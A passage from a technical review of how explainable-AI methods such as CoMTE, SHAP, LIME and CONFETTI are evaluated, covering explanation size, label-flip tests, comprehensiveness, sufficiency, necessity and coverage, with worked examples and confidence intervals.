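Counting statistics for both methods reduces the ratio to 8.5. Counting series gives a ratio of at least 8.5, and more if SHAP's features came from more than 17 series. CoMTE's explanation is much shorter in either unit, so the conclusion holds, but the headline numbers overstate the difference, possibly by a factor of 11.

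The size of LIME's explanations is harder to compare. Its ten features could come from one to ten series, and the leading two came from series that CoMTE had also chosen. Ten was only the software's default, so the comparison is weak evidence about LIME as a method. Ates and colleagues handled this better in a separate test of faithfulness, by running CoMTE's greedy search first and then taking the same number of series from every method.

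Grouping features can also change which attribution looks simpler. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the top feature of both attributions comes from one series and the other nine features come from another. Adding up the shares within each series gives 0.40 and 0.60 for A, and 0.73 and 0.27 for B. The Gini index, which had favoured A, now favours B, at 0.23 against 0.10. *DocXEval* adds up scores within groups of features before computing any of its complexity measures. It also normalises entropy so that documents with different numbers of groups can be compared. Both steps are sensible, but they make the result depend on how the features were grouped.

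### How long is a segment?

Explanation sizes are even harder to compare for the heart recordings. Each recording has 12 leads with 4,096 readings per lead, so SHAP produces 49,152 scores. Li and colleagues compare the thousands of SHAP scores with UniCoMTE's average of 2.93 segments but do not state how long a segment is.

Because of that omission, the average explanation could change anywhere from about three readings, if a segment is a single reading, to about 12,000, or 24% of the recording, if a segment is a whole lead. If segments were one second long, at 400 readings per second, it would change about 1,170 readings.

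SHAP's total is no better as a measure of difficulty, because it depends on the format of the recording. Doubling the sampling rate to 800 readings per second would double the number of scores without giving the cardiologist anything more to understand. Li and colleagues also padded recordings with zeros to reach 4,096 readings, so some of SHAP's scores may be for padding.

If size is measured in readings, LIME's explanations could even be smaller than UniCoMTE's. LIME's ten features were single readings, which together cover 25 milliseconds of signal. UniCoMTE's average explanation covers more readings than that if each segment contains four or more. Ten isolated readings would still be no easier for a cardiologist to interpret than three visible stretches of a heartbeat, so the segment is probably the better unit for the reader. The argument for UniCoMTE then rests on its choice of unit,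 and the average of 2.93 adds little unless the reader knows what is being counted.

Li and colleagues also ran SHAP and LIME on a random subset of the test data rather than on the 149 abnormal recordings that UniCoMTE explained.

### From whole series to single readings

Newer counterfactual methods for time series abandon CoMTE's rule that a series must change completely or not at all. CONFETTI can replace a single reading in a single series. *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* measures size by sparsity, the share of readings left unchanged:

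$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of changed readings}}{t \times d}$$

where $t$ is the number of moments in time and $d$ is here the number of series. Higher is better. Across seven data sets and two neural networks, CONFETTI reached an average of 0.88 at its sparsest setting, while CoMTE reached 0.56. In other words, CONFETTI changed 12% of the readings and CoMTE changed 44%.

Part of that gap results from the choice of unit. The Libras data set has only two series, and replacing one changes half of the readings. A CoMTE explanation that flips the prediction can therefore hardly score above 0.5, however good the search. CoMTE's average was 0.247, compared with 0.850 for CONFETTI.

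The sparsest setting of CONFETTI also has an easier target. It requires a probability of only 0.51 for the new class, whereas the target in CoMTE's search is 0.95. When CONFETTI must also reach 0.95, its average sparsity falls to between 0.81 and 0.82, depending on the network, which is still well above CoMTE's 0.54 to 0.57. CONFETTI flipped every prediction to be explained and CoMTE flipped between 91% and 93%, so CONFETTI's higher sparsity doesn't come from leaving more predictions unflipped. However, the benchmark allowed CoMTE only one distractor per explanation, which may have prevented it from finding some shorter explanations.

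CONFETTI's explanations are therefore smaller when measured in readings, but they may change more series, which the sparsity score does not measure. The hand-signal data set that Ates and colleagues also used has 24 series of 51 readings each in this benchmark, or 1,224 readings in total. CoMTE's sparsity of 0.719 corresponds to about 344 changed readings, or roughly seven whole series. CONFETTI's 0.880 corresponds to about 147 readings. But CONFETTI chooses a window of time and may change any series within it, so those 147 readings could be spread across all 24 series, with about six in each. A person would then have to look at 24 plots instead of seven.

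How changes are spread over time also matters. Ten consecutive readings can show one event, such as a missing peak, while ten scattered readings look like noise. Sparsity is the same in both cases, so Multi-SpaCE, another search method for time series, searches for changes that are concentrated as well as few.

The other methods in the CONFETTI benchmark show how much two valid explanations can differ in size when size is counted in single readings. TSEvo, which also works at this level, had an average sparsity of about 0.01, meaning that it altered almost every reading. A method that works in a finer unit can produce small explanations, but only if it searches for them.

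### What a fair comparison has to fix

The unit should be whatever the reader has to interpret. The supercomputer engineers interpret whole series, so SHAP's scores for the 11 statistics of a series can be added together before counting. For a cardiologist, a wave or an interval in one lead may be a better unit than a reading or the full trace, but researchers then need to define it before they run any method, and give its length. Where explanations can alter part of a series, reporting both the number of series and the number of readings they change is more informative than reporting only one.

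An attribution also needs a rule for which scores to include, and the same rule has to apply to every method. Results at several thresholds would show whether the ranking depends on the threshold, as it did for A and B. The methods should explain the same predictions of the same classifier, and counterfactual methods should use the same target class and probability.

Even then, explanations with equal counts may not take equal effort to read, since CoMTE plots each series next to its replacement and SHAP gives only numbers. Also, replacing CoMTE's two series for the memory leak is enough to flip the prediction, but replacing the two series with the highest SHAP scores might not be. If flipping it took ten of them, ten would be the fairer size to compare with CoMTE's two.

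## Testing whether an attribution's top features flip the prediction

An attribution's length does not show how many of its features would have to change before the prediction changes. To find out, researchers can remove the highest-scored features from the input, rerun the classifier and check whether the label has changed. Most of these tests come from work on text, where the features are words.

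### Counting flips and averaging probabilities

Two of the tests use label flips. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, removed only the highest-scored word from each text and reported the flip rate, which is the share of texts whose label changed. A higher rate is better. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items in ranked order until the label changed and recorded the fraction removed. A lower fraction is better, because a good ranking should put the items behind the decision at the top.

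Suppose a classifier gives the ten-word review "I thought the acting in this film was truly wonderful" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and only "truly" and "wonderful" affect it. Without "truly" the probability is 0.80, without "wonderful" it is 0.60, and without both it is 0.40, which makes the label negative. One attribution ranks "wonderful" first and "truly" second, while another ranks "truly" first, "acting" second and "wonderful" third. Removing words in ranked order flips the label after two removals under the first ranking, or 0.2 of the words, and after three under the second, or 0.3.

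Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure changes in probability instead. DeYoung and colleagues paired comprehensiveness, the probability lost when someone deletes the explanation's words, with sufficiency, the probability lost when only those words remain. Both definitions assume a fixed set of words, but an attribution only supplies an order. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, therefore average over every possible cut-off:

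$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\bigr] \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(\hat{x}^{(l)})\bigr]$$

Here $L$ is the number of words, $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ is the text without its $l$ highest-ranked words, and $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ contains only those $l$ words. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, $\kappa$, because the probability falls early as words are removed, and low sufficiency, $\sigma$, because the probability recovers early as they are added back.

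| Measure | "wonderful", "truly", … | "truly", "acting", "wonderful", … |
|---|---|---|
| Flip after removing the top word | No | No |
| Fraction removed before the first flip | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The measures give the same result here about which ranking is better, but they can differ. A removal can lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.55 without flipping the label, while a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 flips it. Flip measures therefore depend partly on the classifier's initial confidence. Their advantage is that they describe the decision itself, and the number of removals before a flip is in the same unit as the size of a counterfactual explanation.

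### A small fraction can be a long list

Chrysostomou and Aletras ran both flip tests on five collections of texts. Their classifiers use attention, a component that weights each word when the model combines the words into one representation. The most effective ranking scored each word by its attention weight multiplied by that weight's gradient, which is how steeply the output changes with the weight. The table gives the results for this ranking, with the number of words estimated from the average text length.

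| Texts | Average words | Flip rate, top word | Fraction removed | Words removed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST film reviews | 20 | 24.1% | 0.33 | 7 |
| ADR tweets | 22 | 6.0% | 0.77 | 17 |
| AG news | 34 | 5.2% | 0.46 | 16 |
| IMDB film reviews | 185 | 10.3% | 0.17 | 31 |
| MIMIC hospital records | 2,180 | 4.3% | 0.10 | 220 |

The hospital records have the best fraction but also the longest list, at 220 words. An explanation that long would be hard for anyone to take in, so the fraction can't replace a word count as a measure of comprehensibility.

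Researchers also differ over texts whose label never changes. Serrano and Smith leave them out, while Zhou and Shah record a fraction of 1 for them. If nine texts flip at 0.2 and a tenth never flips, the average is 0.20 under the first rule and 0.28 under the second.

Even a correct count of the features removed before a prediction flips doesn't show whether removing fewer could have flipped it. Serrano and Smith wanted to compare each ranking with the smallest set that flips the label, but the number of sets to try grows exponentially. They instead compared rankings with one another, setting attention weights to zero inside the model and rescaling the rest. If removing weights in order of gradient flips the label after fewer removals than removing them in order of attention, the attention ranking did not give the smallest set. For every model that mixed information between neighbouring words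 or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

Comparisons between classifiers are harder to interpret. Chrysostomou and Aletras used the flip tests to support TaSc, a modification that gives each word in the vocabulary an extra score that ignores context. On the hospital records, one version of TaSc cut the average number of removals from 220 to 44. But adding TaSc changes the classifier, and the new one's labels may be easier to flip. When Serrano and Smith took out the part of their models that mixes in context, labels flipped much sooner, in most cases even when they removed items in random order. They read this as a sign of more brittle decisions. A random ranking on the same classifier is therefore a necessary baseline.

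### Redundant evidence

Zhou and Shah use the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful" to show a weakness of the top-word test. Any one of the three adjectives may be enough for a positive label. Removing a single word then does not change the label, so every attribution fails the test, including one that ranks the three adjectives first.

Continuing down the ranking solves this problem. If the ranking starts with the adjectives, removing three of the seven words flips the label, a fraction of 0.43. If it puts "movie" second, flipping the label takes four words, or 0.57. Removing several words together also improves comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is excellent from the first word, because one adjective alone preserves the label.

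Longer texts often repeat the evidence for their label. Serrano and Smith removed either the item with the highest attention weight or a random one, using models that typically weighed ten or fewer sentences. On their four data sets, between 84% and 90% of documents kept their label after either removal. They suggest that a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. A low flip rate for the top feature may therefore reflect redundancy in the documents more than the quality of the attribution.

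### What takes the place of a removed word

Removing a feature always means giving the classifier a different input, even if that is only a shorter text. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) examined the review "read book forget movie", which their classifier had wrongly labelled positive. The usual replacement is a placeholder for unknown words, but this classifier treated the placeholder itself as positive, so using it would have pushed the prediction towards the label it already had. Watson and colleagues used the word "plate" instead, and found that substituting it for "read", "forget" or "movie" was enough to make the label negative.

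Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) treat how a word is removed as part of the measure's definition. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, they compare five methods: deleting the word, setting its internal representation to zero, inserting a special mask symbol, averaging over plausible substitutes, and making the model's attention skip the word. Most of these produce inputs unlike anything in the training data.

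Hase and colleagues object that such texts make importance scores misleading, because people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a model learns the sentiment of single words and never sees the mask symbol in training. Every test that masks a word then compares the prediction with the model's response to the mask, which depends largely on the model's design and random starting weights, and not on any data. An earlier objection was that nobody can tell whether the prediction changed because information was removed or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues don't find this convincing, since for one trained model the replacement certainly caused the change.

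The proposed remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well, by adding a copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six data sets, but the explanation scores changed drastically. This works while a classifier is still being built, but retraining one already in use would mean testing explanations of a different model.

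CoMTE's distractors make placeholders unnecessary, but its edited input can still be unusual, since it combines series from two different runs.

### Necessity and sufficiency in tables of data

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid choosing a replacement at all. They let a counterfactual method search for new values and restrict which features it may change. To test whether a feature is necessary for the original prediction, they allow only that feature to change:

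$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\sum_{i,\,x_j \neq a} \mathbb{1}(CF_i)}{nCF \cdot N}$$

Here $x_j$ is the feature, $a$ is its original value, $N$ is the number of cases and $nCF$ is the number of different counterfactuals requested for each case. The sum counts the valid counterfactuals found. With 200 cases, four counterfactuals requested per case and 240 valid ones found, necessity is 240 out of 800, or 30%.

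To test sufficiency, they hold the feature at its original value and let all the others change. If the feature is enough to secure the prediction, the search should now fail:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}(CF_i)}{nCF \cdot N} - \frac{\sum_{i,\,x_j \leftarrow a} \mathbb{1}(CF_i)}{nCF \cdot N}$$

The first term is the success rate when every feature may change, and the second is the rate when $x_j$ is held fixed. If the rates are 100% and 95%, sufficiency is 5%. Higher is better here, whereas DeYoung and colleagues define sufficiency as a loss of probability, so lower is better.

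A feature's attribution score does not always match its ability to flip the prediction. For example, a classifier with two variables, each between 0 and 1, outputs 1 when $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \geq 0.5$. When both variables equal 1, the sum is 0.55 and the output is 1. LIME and SHAP give $x_1$ much more importance because its coefficient is larger. But reducing either $x_1$ to 0.88 or $x_2$ to 0.49, with the other held at 1, flips the output, because the original sum is only 0.05 above the threshold.

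The variables still differ in how reliably they do this. If all values are equally likely, changing $x_1$ alone flips the output about 89% of the time, and changing $x_2$ alone flips it 50% of the time. Holding $x_1$ at 1 while $x_2$ varies preserves the output 50% of the time, and holding $x_2$ at 1 while $x_1$ varies preserves it only 11% of the time. The larger score for $x_1$ ranks the variables correctly, but a reader can't tell from it that either variable can change the outcome.

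### How LIME and SHAP performed

Mothilal and colleagues tested the three highest-ranked features from LIME and SHAP on 200 random cases from each of three data sets. Adult-Income and LendingClub have eight features each, and German-Credit has 20. They searched for counterfactuals with the method of Wachter and colleagues, restarting it from random points when they needed more than one, and with DiCE, which looks for several counterfactuals that differ from one another.

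On German-Credit, no top-three feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. The features outside the top three, changed together, had a necessity of almost 100%. Sufficiency was near zero on German-Credit and Adult-Income, so holding a top feature constant hardly ever prevented a flip. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient.

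The comparison on German-Credit is unfair, however, because it compares one feature with 17, and almost any group that large might flip the prediction, whatever the features' ranks. It would be fairer to compare the top feature with another single feature. By that measure the rankings did reasonably well, since higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity. The main exception was LIME's second feature on Adult-Income, which was usually education. Changing the top three features together raised necessity, though it was still below 100% when the researchers requested more than one counterfactual.

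The number of counterfactuals requested also limits the score. On LendingClub the dominant feature is a loan grade with seven levels, which LIME ranked first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature alone produced a counterfactual almost every time when only one was requested. Necessity fell quickly as more were requested, partly because the grade has only six alternative values, so its necessity cannot exceed 75% when eight counterfactuals are requested. A yes-or-no feature has one alternative, which limits its necessity to 25% with four requests. Results for a single request are the easiest to interpret as a flip test.

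Mothilal and colleagues also tested a neural network that predicts hospital admission from 222 features. LIME's ranking failed even by the milder standard, because changing its third feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about 26% of cases the third feature was the severity level that a triage nurse had assigned, which LIME evidently ranked too low.

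Watson and colleagues tested whole sets of features. They took reference cases, copied into them the values of a few features from the case being explained, and measured how often the classifier then gave the explained case's label. This is close to a CoMTE substitution in reverse. Their method, LENS, searches every subset of features for small ones that reliably produce a label. On 50 cases from German-Credit and 25 emails from a spam filter's data, LENS's best subset of each size from one to nine scored higher than the same number of SHAP's top features.

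SHAP's highest-scored features, taken together, were therefore not the most effective set of their size. One reason is that SHAP averages a feature's contribution over all the groups it could join, and the best individual features may provide overlapping evidence. But LENS was almost certain to score higher, because Watson and colleagues picked its subsets by the same score that they used to compare the methods. The comparison therefore shows only how large the gap was. LENS could also examine every subset only because the emails had just ten components, and thus 1,023 non-empty subsets. The supercomputer data have 839 variables, too many for an exhaustive search.

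### Explanations that optimise their own score

Zhou and Shah turn this difficulty into a general objection. If a measure captures the quality of an explanation, researchers could search directly for the explanation with the best score and would have no reason to use LIME or SHAP. Zhou and Shah call a measure solvable when such a search is possible. Formally, an explanation $e^*$ solves a measure $m$ for an input $x$ if $m(x, e^*) \geq m(x, e)$ for every other explanation $e$.

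Occlusion is a simple attribution method that scores each word by how much the prediction changes when only that word is deleted. Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion is optimal for the top-word flip rate, because the word it ranks first is the one whose deletion changes the prediction most.

The proof needs a qualification when there are more than two classes. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Deleting one word changes them to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and deleting another changes them to 0.37, 0.40 and 0.23. The first deletion lowers the predicted class's probability more, so occlusion ranks that word higher, but only the second deletion flips the label.

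Zhou and Shah's own experiment has two classes, positive and negative film reviews, so the theorem holds there without qualification. Occlusion's flip rate of 26.4% is the highest any attribution could achieve, so about 74% of the sentences contain no single word whose deletion changes the label. LIME's 25.5% and SHAP's 23.0% are close to that maximum. Occlusion did worse than both on the fraction of words removed before the first flip, at 40.6% against 28.1% for LIME and 36.1% for SHAP, because it never tests words in combination.

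Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are harder to solve. They depend only on how the words are ranked, but an average sentence of 19 words has about $10^{17}$ possible rankings. Zhou and Shah use beam search, which builds the ranking from the top. It tries each word in first place and keeps the 100 best beginnings, then extends each with every remaining word and again keeps the best 100, repeating this until all the words are ranked. This works because both measures are sums over successive cut-offs, so an unfinished ranking already has a partial score. Keeping one beginning instead of 100 would make it a greedy search like CoMTE's.

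The search maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Beam search took 4.37 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. With a beam width of one, it took 0.38 seconds and still gave a difference of 0.697. Hase and colleagues had found a similar result the year before with another search procedure, which improved comprehensiveness by up to 17 points over the next best method.

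### Does the search exploit the measure?

A high score means little if the search has found quirks of the measure rather than the words the classifier relies on. Zhou and Shah checked for this in several ways, including testing the search's rankings on measures it had not optimised. The rankings still did well. Removing the top-ranked words flipped labels after 25.2% of the words were gone, the best result of any method, and removing the top word alone flipped 25.0% of labels.

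Zhou and Shah then added random noise to the ranks. If a word's rank came from an unusual effect in one particular incomplete sentence, its influence should disappear when the order changed. The scores fell a little faster than those of other methods on two measures, but they stayed the highest even with heavy noise.

Neither check is fully independent, because the other measures also delete words and track the output of the same classifier. Zhou and Shah ran a stricter test in which they arranged in advance what the classifiers would rely on. They gave the training reviews random labels and inserted words or sentences that revealed the label, so an accurate classifier had to use the insertions. Beam search identified single inserted words perfectly, as did LIME and occlusion in most versions of the test. For inserted sentences, beam search found 92% of the relevant words when only positive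 reviews had insertions, and LIME found 84%. When both classes had insertions, beam search found 67% and LIME found 72%. SHAP was the better method when the clues were substitutions of common words such as "a" and "the".

The search is clearly not producing nonsense, which was the most serious form of the worry. But these results don't show that a higher score means a better explanation, because the method with by far the best score was only sometimes the best at finding the known clues. Zhou and Shah themselves recommend judging explanations by whether they help people with a practical task.

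CoMTE's advantage in size is circular in the same way. Its search is built to keep substitutions few, a goal that SHAP was not designed for. Ates and colleagues' finding that CoMTE's explanations are smaller than SHAP's confirms that the search works as designed, but it is not independent evidence that the explanations are easier to understand.

A flip test on the supercomputer data would make the comparison more informative, though still biased. An engineer could replace the series that SHAP ranks highest, one at a time and from the same distractor, until the label changed. CoMTE would still have an advantage, because its greedy search picks each series for its effect on that prediction. In practice, the gap would matter little if SHAP's order needed three series where CoMTE needed two, but a great deal if it needed 50. Independent evidence has to come from outside the search, such as from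 trying the explanation on other cases or giving it to readers.

### Attributions for models that generate text

Flip tests suit classifiers with a few labels. Serrano and Smith warned that they are probably too coarse for language modelling, where a model predicts the next word from a huge vocabulary and almost any edit might change the prediction. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) measure how far an edit shifts the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. They study models, including Llama and Mistral, that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

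Soft tests also make gentler edits, because they keep or remove each word with a probability set by its score. Soft sufficiency tends to keep high-scored words, whereas soft comprehensiveness tends to remove them. In a soft sufficiency test, for example, a word with a score of 0.8 stays in about four trials out of five. In Huang and Chan's version, higher values are better for both measures. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) describes a variant that masks part of each word's internal representation, and includes the hard and soft versions of both measures in its evaluation.

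Huang and Chan found that the original soft scores depend heavily on how high the attribution scores are overall. A method that gives most words high scores keeps more of the text, so the output stays closer to the original whether or not the scores are sensible. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while DeepLIFT, an established attribution method, kept 20. The random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, higher than DeepLIFT's 0.087 and that of every other existing method in the comparison.

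Their correction makes all methods keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. It raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. Scores of 0.64 and 0.16 have a mean of 0.40, for example, and raising them to the power 0.5 gives 0.80 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.60. The order of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and average over the resulting curve.

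With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models, but on comprehensiveness with Llama they still beat three real methods, including raw attention. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above 0.5, meaning that the edit kept (for sufficiency) or removed (for comprehensiveness) more than half of the words in expectation. Either the highest-scored words are in the wrong order or the model needs a lot of context to do the task. Huang and Chan can't tell which, but neither possibility favours short explanations of these models.

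Flip tests can still be used when the prompt restricts a language model to a few answers, such as "Positive" or "Negative". Huang and Chan deleted words 5% at a time and recorded how often the answer had flipped at each step. They then reversed the test, adding words back in order of importance. Their attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on corrected comprehensiveness for both models, but when words were added back, it beat only random scores and one other method. They explain that Grad-ELLM spreads its scores over many words, so a little noise is enough to change the order of the top-ranked words.

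The scoring behind Grad-ELLM's lead on comprehensiveness is also partly circular. The method combines information from several of the model's layers, and Huang and Chan chose the number of layers for each model and data set by trying five settings and keeping the one with the best corrected soft scores. Most of the competing methods ran with default settings. On Mistral the lead was 0.520 to 0.517, small enough that the choice of the number of layers alone could account for it.

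## Coverage: how many other predictions one explanation flips

Coverage tests whether the edit made to the source case would also flip other cases' predictions, which a flip test on the source case alone can't show. It makes the same edit in the rest of the condition, meaning the other cases with the same true class and the same predicted class as the source case.

### Carrying an edit to other cases

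The researcher searches for an explanation once, on the source case, with that case's true class as the target, and then reuses the resulting variables and distractor on the other cases.

In symbols, let $G$ be the condition, $s$ the source case, $A_s$ the diagonal matrix that marks its substituted variables, and $d_s$ its distractor. Applying the explanation of $s$ to another case $i$ gives

$$x'_{i,s} = (I_m - A_s)\,x_i + A_s\,d_s$$

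and the coverage of the explanation is

$$\text{coverage}(s) = \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{i \in G,\; i \neq s}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(x'_{i,s}) = c\bigr]$$

where $|G|$ is the number of cases in the condition, $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's label and $c$ is the target class. The coverage of a whole condition is the average of this quantity over all its possible source cases.

The formula leaves out the source case because a valid explanation flips it by definition. Counting it would raise the score, especially in a small condition. The formula also counts a flip only when the prediction changes to the target class. Li and colleagues do the same by counting corrected diagnoses, while Ates and colleagues refer only to flipping the prediction. The difference matters when there are three or more classes, because an edit can then replace one wrong label with another.

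CoMTE's search aims for a target probability of 0.95, but another case counts towards coverage as soon as its label changes. That margin should help an explanation flip other cases, since they can respond less strongly and still change label. Some searches find no valid explanation for some source cases. The researcher then has to decide whether to give those cases a coverage of zero or leave them out of the average, and should report the choice.

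Other papers use "coverage" and "generalisability" for different quantities. In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026), coverage is the share of cases whose values fall inside an explanation's ranges, which is the usual sense for rules. In *GCFX* (2026), it is the share of cases with a given label that a small set of counterfactuals can explain within a cost limit. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) measures generalisability by splitting a set of images into random halves and comparing the most frequent explanations in each. Long explanations tend to score lower on that measure, because two explanations that differ by one concept count as entirely different. None of these measures involves applying the edit from one case to another.

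### Five false alarms

Suppose a classifier labels a computer "fault" when its four readings add up to more than 10, and "healthy" otherwise. The distractor is a healthy computer whose readings are all 2. Five other healthy computers, A to E, have set off false alarms. The table gives the smallest explanation for each, and the total each computer would have after the same edit. A total of 10 or less is a flip, and brackets mark the source case.

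| Source | Readings | Readings replaced | A | B | C | D | E | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 3, 2, 2 | 1st | (9) | 9 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 25% |
| B | 6, 2, 3, 2 | 1st | 9 | (9) | 14 | 12 | 15 | 25% |
| C | 2, 7, 2, 3 | 2nd | 13 | 13 | (9) | 11 | 15 | 0% |
| D | 5, 6, 2, 2 | 1st and 2nd | 8 | 9 | 9 | (8) | 14 | 75% |
| E | 3, 3, 4, 6 | 3rd and 4th | 14 | 12 | 13 | 15 | (10) | 0% |

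Replacing A's first reading corrects A and also B, whose first reading is high too. It doesn't correct C, whose first reading is already 2. D has two fairly high readings, so its explanation has to replace both, which also corrects A, B and C. E has a different problem, and its explanation corrects none of the others.

The mean coverage is 25%, but a researcher who tried only one source case could have reported 0%, 25% or 75%, depending on the case. Coverage isn't symmetric, since D's explanation corrects A but A's doesn't correct D. Counting each source case as a success for its own explanation would raise the mean from 25% to 40%.

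The distractor also affects coverage. If its readings were all 0, A's smallest explanation would still replace only the first reading, but the new value would be more extreme, so the edit would correct D as well as B and double A's coverage to 50%. If the new value is extreme enough, the edit becomes a universal perturbation, which flips the prediction for almost any input.

A mean of 25% also needs a baseline. Suppose the researcher replaced readings at random instead of searching, one each for A, B and C and two each for D and E. Averaged over all possible choices, coverage would be 12.5% for A, B and C and about 42% for D and E, for an overall mean of 24%. The explanations in the table are all valid and as small as possible, yet they transfer barely better than random edits of the same size. With 839 series to choose from, a random pair would seldom include a relevant series, so real explanations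 should beat the baseline more easily. Much of their coverage might still come from cases so close to the class boundary that many edits would flip them.

In another respect, the mean understates how well the explanations cover the false alarms. D's explanation corrects A, B, C and D, and E's corrects E, so two explanations are enough to correct all five. An engineer who wants to know how many explanations to read would learn more from that number than from the mean coverage.

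### Three faults that a classifier confuses

Ates and colleagues measured coverage on the supercomputer data, where their random forest confused three faults with one another. The faults came from programs that take up processor time, cache (a small, fast memory close to the processor) or memory bandwidth. The researchers explained every misclassified test window and tried each explanation on the other windows with the same true and predicted fault.

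| True fault | Predicted fault | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Cache | 1.00 |
| Memory bandwidth | Cache | 0.48 |
| Cache | Processor | 0.37 |
| Memory bandwidth | Processor | 0.34 |
| Processor | Memory bandwidth | 0.28 |
| Cache | Memory bandwidth | 0.13 |

The six values have a mean of 0.43, which fits the paper's summary that an explanation applies to over 40% of similar errors on average. Without the perfect score of 1.00, the mean is 0.32. Ates and colleagues do not give the number of windows in each condition, so it is hard to tell how reliable the perfect score is. If that condition contained only two windows, two successful trials would be enough to produce it. With independent trials that each had only a 32% chance of success, that would happen about one time in ten.

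The windows also overlap. Each lasts 45 seconds and shares 30 seconds with the next, so a classifier that misclassifies one will probably misclassify the other, and an explanation that works for both has hardly generalised. Each run also produced four recordings, one from each computer the application ran on, which adds to the problem. Counting only flips in windows from other runs would be a stricter test, but Ates and colleagues don't describe such a restriction. They also left out the baseline of randomly chosen variables that they had used in their tests of faithfulness and robustness.

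They conclude that engineers can get a general idea of the classifier's errors from a few explanations and needn't inspect every one. This may well be true, since two explanations were enough to correct all five false alarms, even though mean coverage was only 25%. The conclusion is least convincing for cache faults that the forest labelled as memory-bandwidth faults, where one explanation corrected about one in eight of the other errors. Counting how many explanations it takes to correct all the errors in a condition would settle whether a few are enough.

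### Heart recordings and small samples

Li and colleagues measured coverage on normal heart recordings that their classifier had misread as showing one of six abnormalities. For each abnormality, they explained one representative recording and applied the same substitutions to the others. To each percentage, the table adds the matching whole number of flips, where one exists, and a 95% confidence interval.

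| Wrong diagnosis | Recordings | Coverage | Matching count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus bradycardia (slow heartbeat) | 32 | 58% | 18 of 31 | 41–74% |
| First-degree atrioventricular block | 49 | 57% | 28 of 49 | 43–70% |
| Sinus tachycardia (fast heartbeat) | 35 | 53% | 18 of 34 | 37–69% |
| Right bundle branch block | 34 | 49% | none | 33–65% |
| Left bundle branch block | 38 | 47% | 18 of 38 | 32–63% |
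| Atrial fibrillation | 8 | 43% | 3 of 7 | 16–75% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed coverage, $n$ is the number of cases tried, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Atrial fibrillation has so few recordings that its true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 75%. Li and colleagues single out bradycardia and first-degree block as having the highest coverage, but every interval in the table includes the range from 43% to 63%, so the six diagnoses may all have the same coverage.

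The counts are inferences, because the percentages don't all fit the same rule. Three match a whole number of flips only if the total excludes the source recording, and two match only if it is included. The 49% for right bundle branch block doesn't match a whole number of flips out of either 33 or 34 recordings, so its interval assumes 49% of 34.

None of the intervals accounts for the choice of source case, which moved the score from 0% to 75% in the five-computer example. Li and colleagues do not explain how they chose their representative recordings. If they picked typical ones, the explanations probably transfer better than an average recording's would. CoMTE's evaluation avoids this problem by using every error as a source, but its averages need a different kind of interval. Five cases give 20 pairs of source and target, but the pairs are not independent, because each case appears in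 eight of them. The mean in the example is also unstable. Dropping computer D lowers it from 25% to 17%, and dropping E raises it to 42%. Resampling whole cases many times and recalculating the mean each time would give a more realistic interval than treating the pairs as independent.

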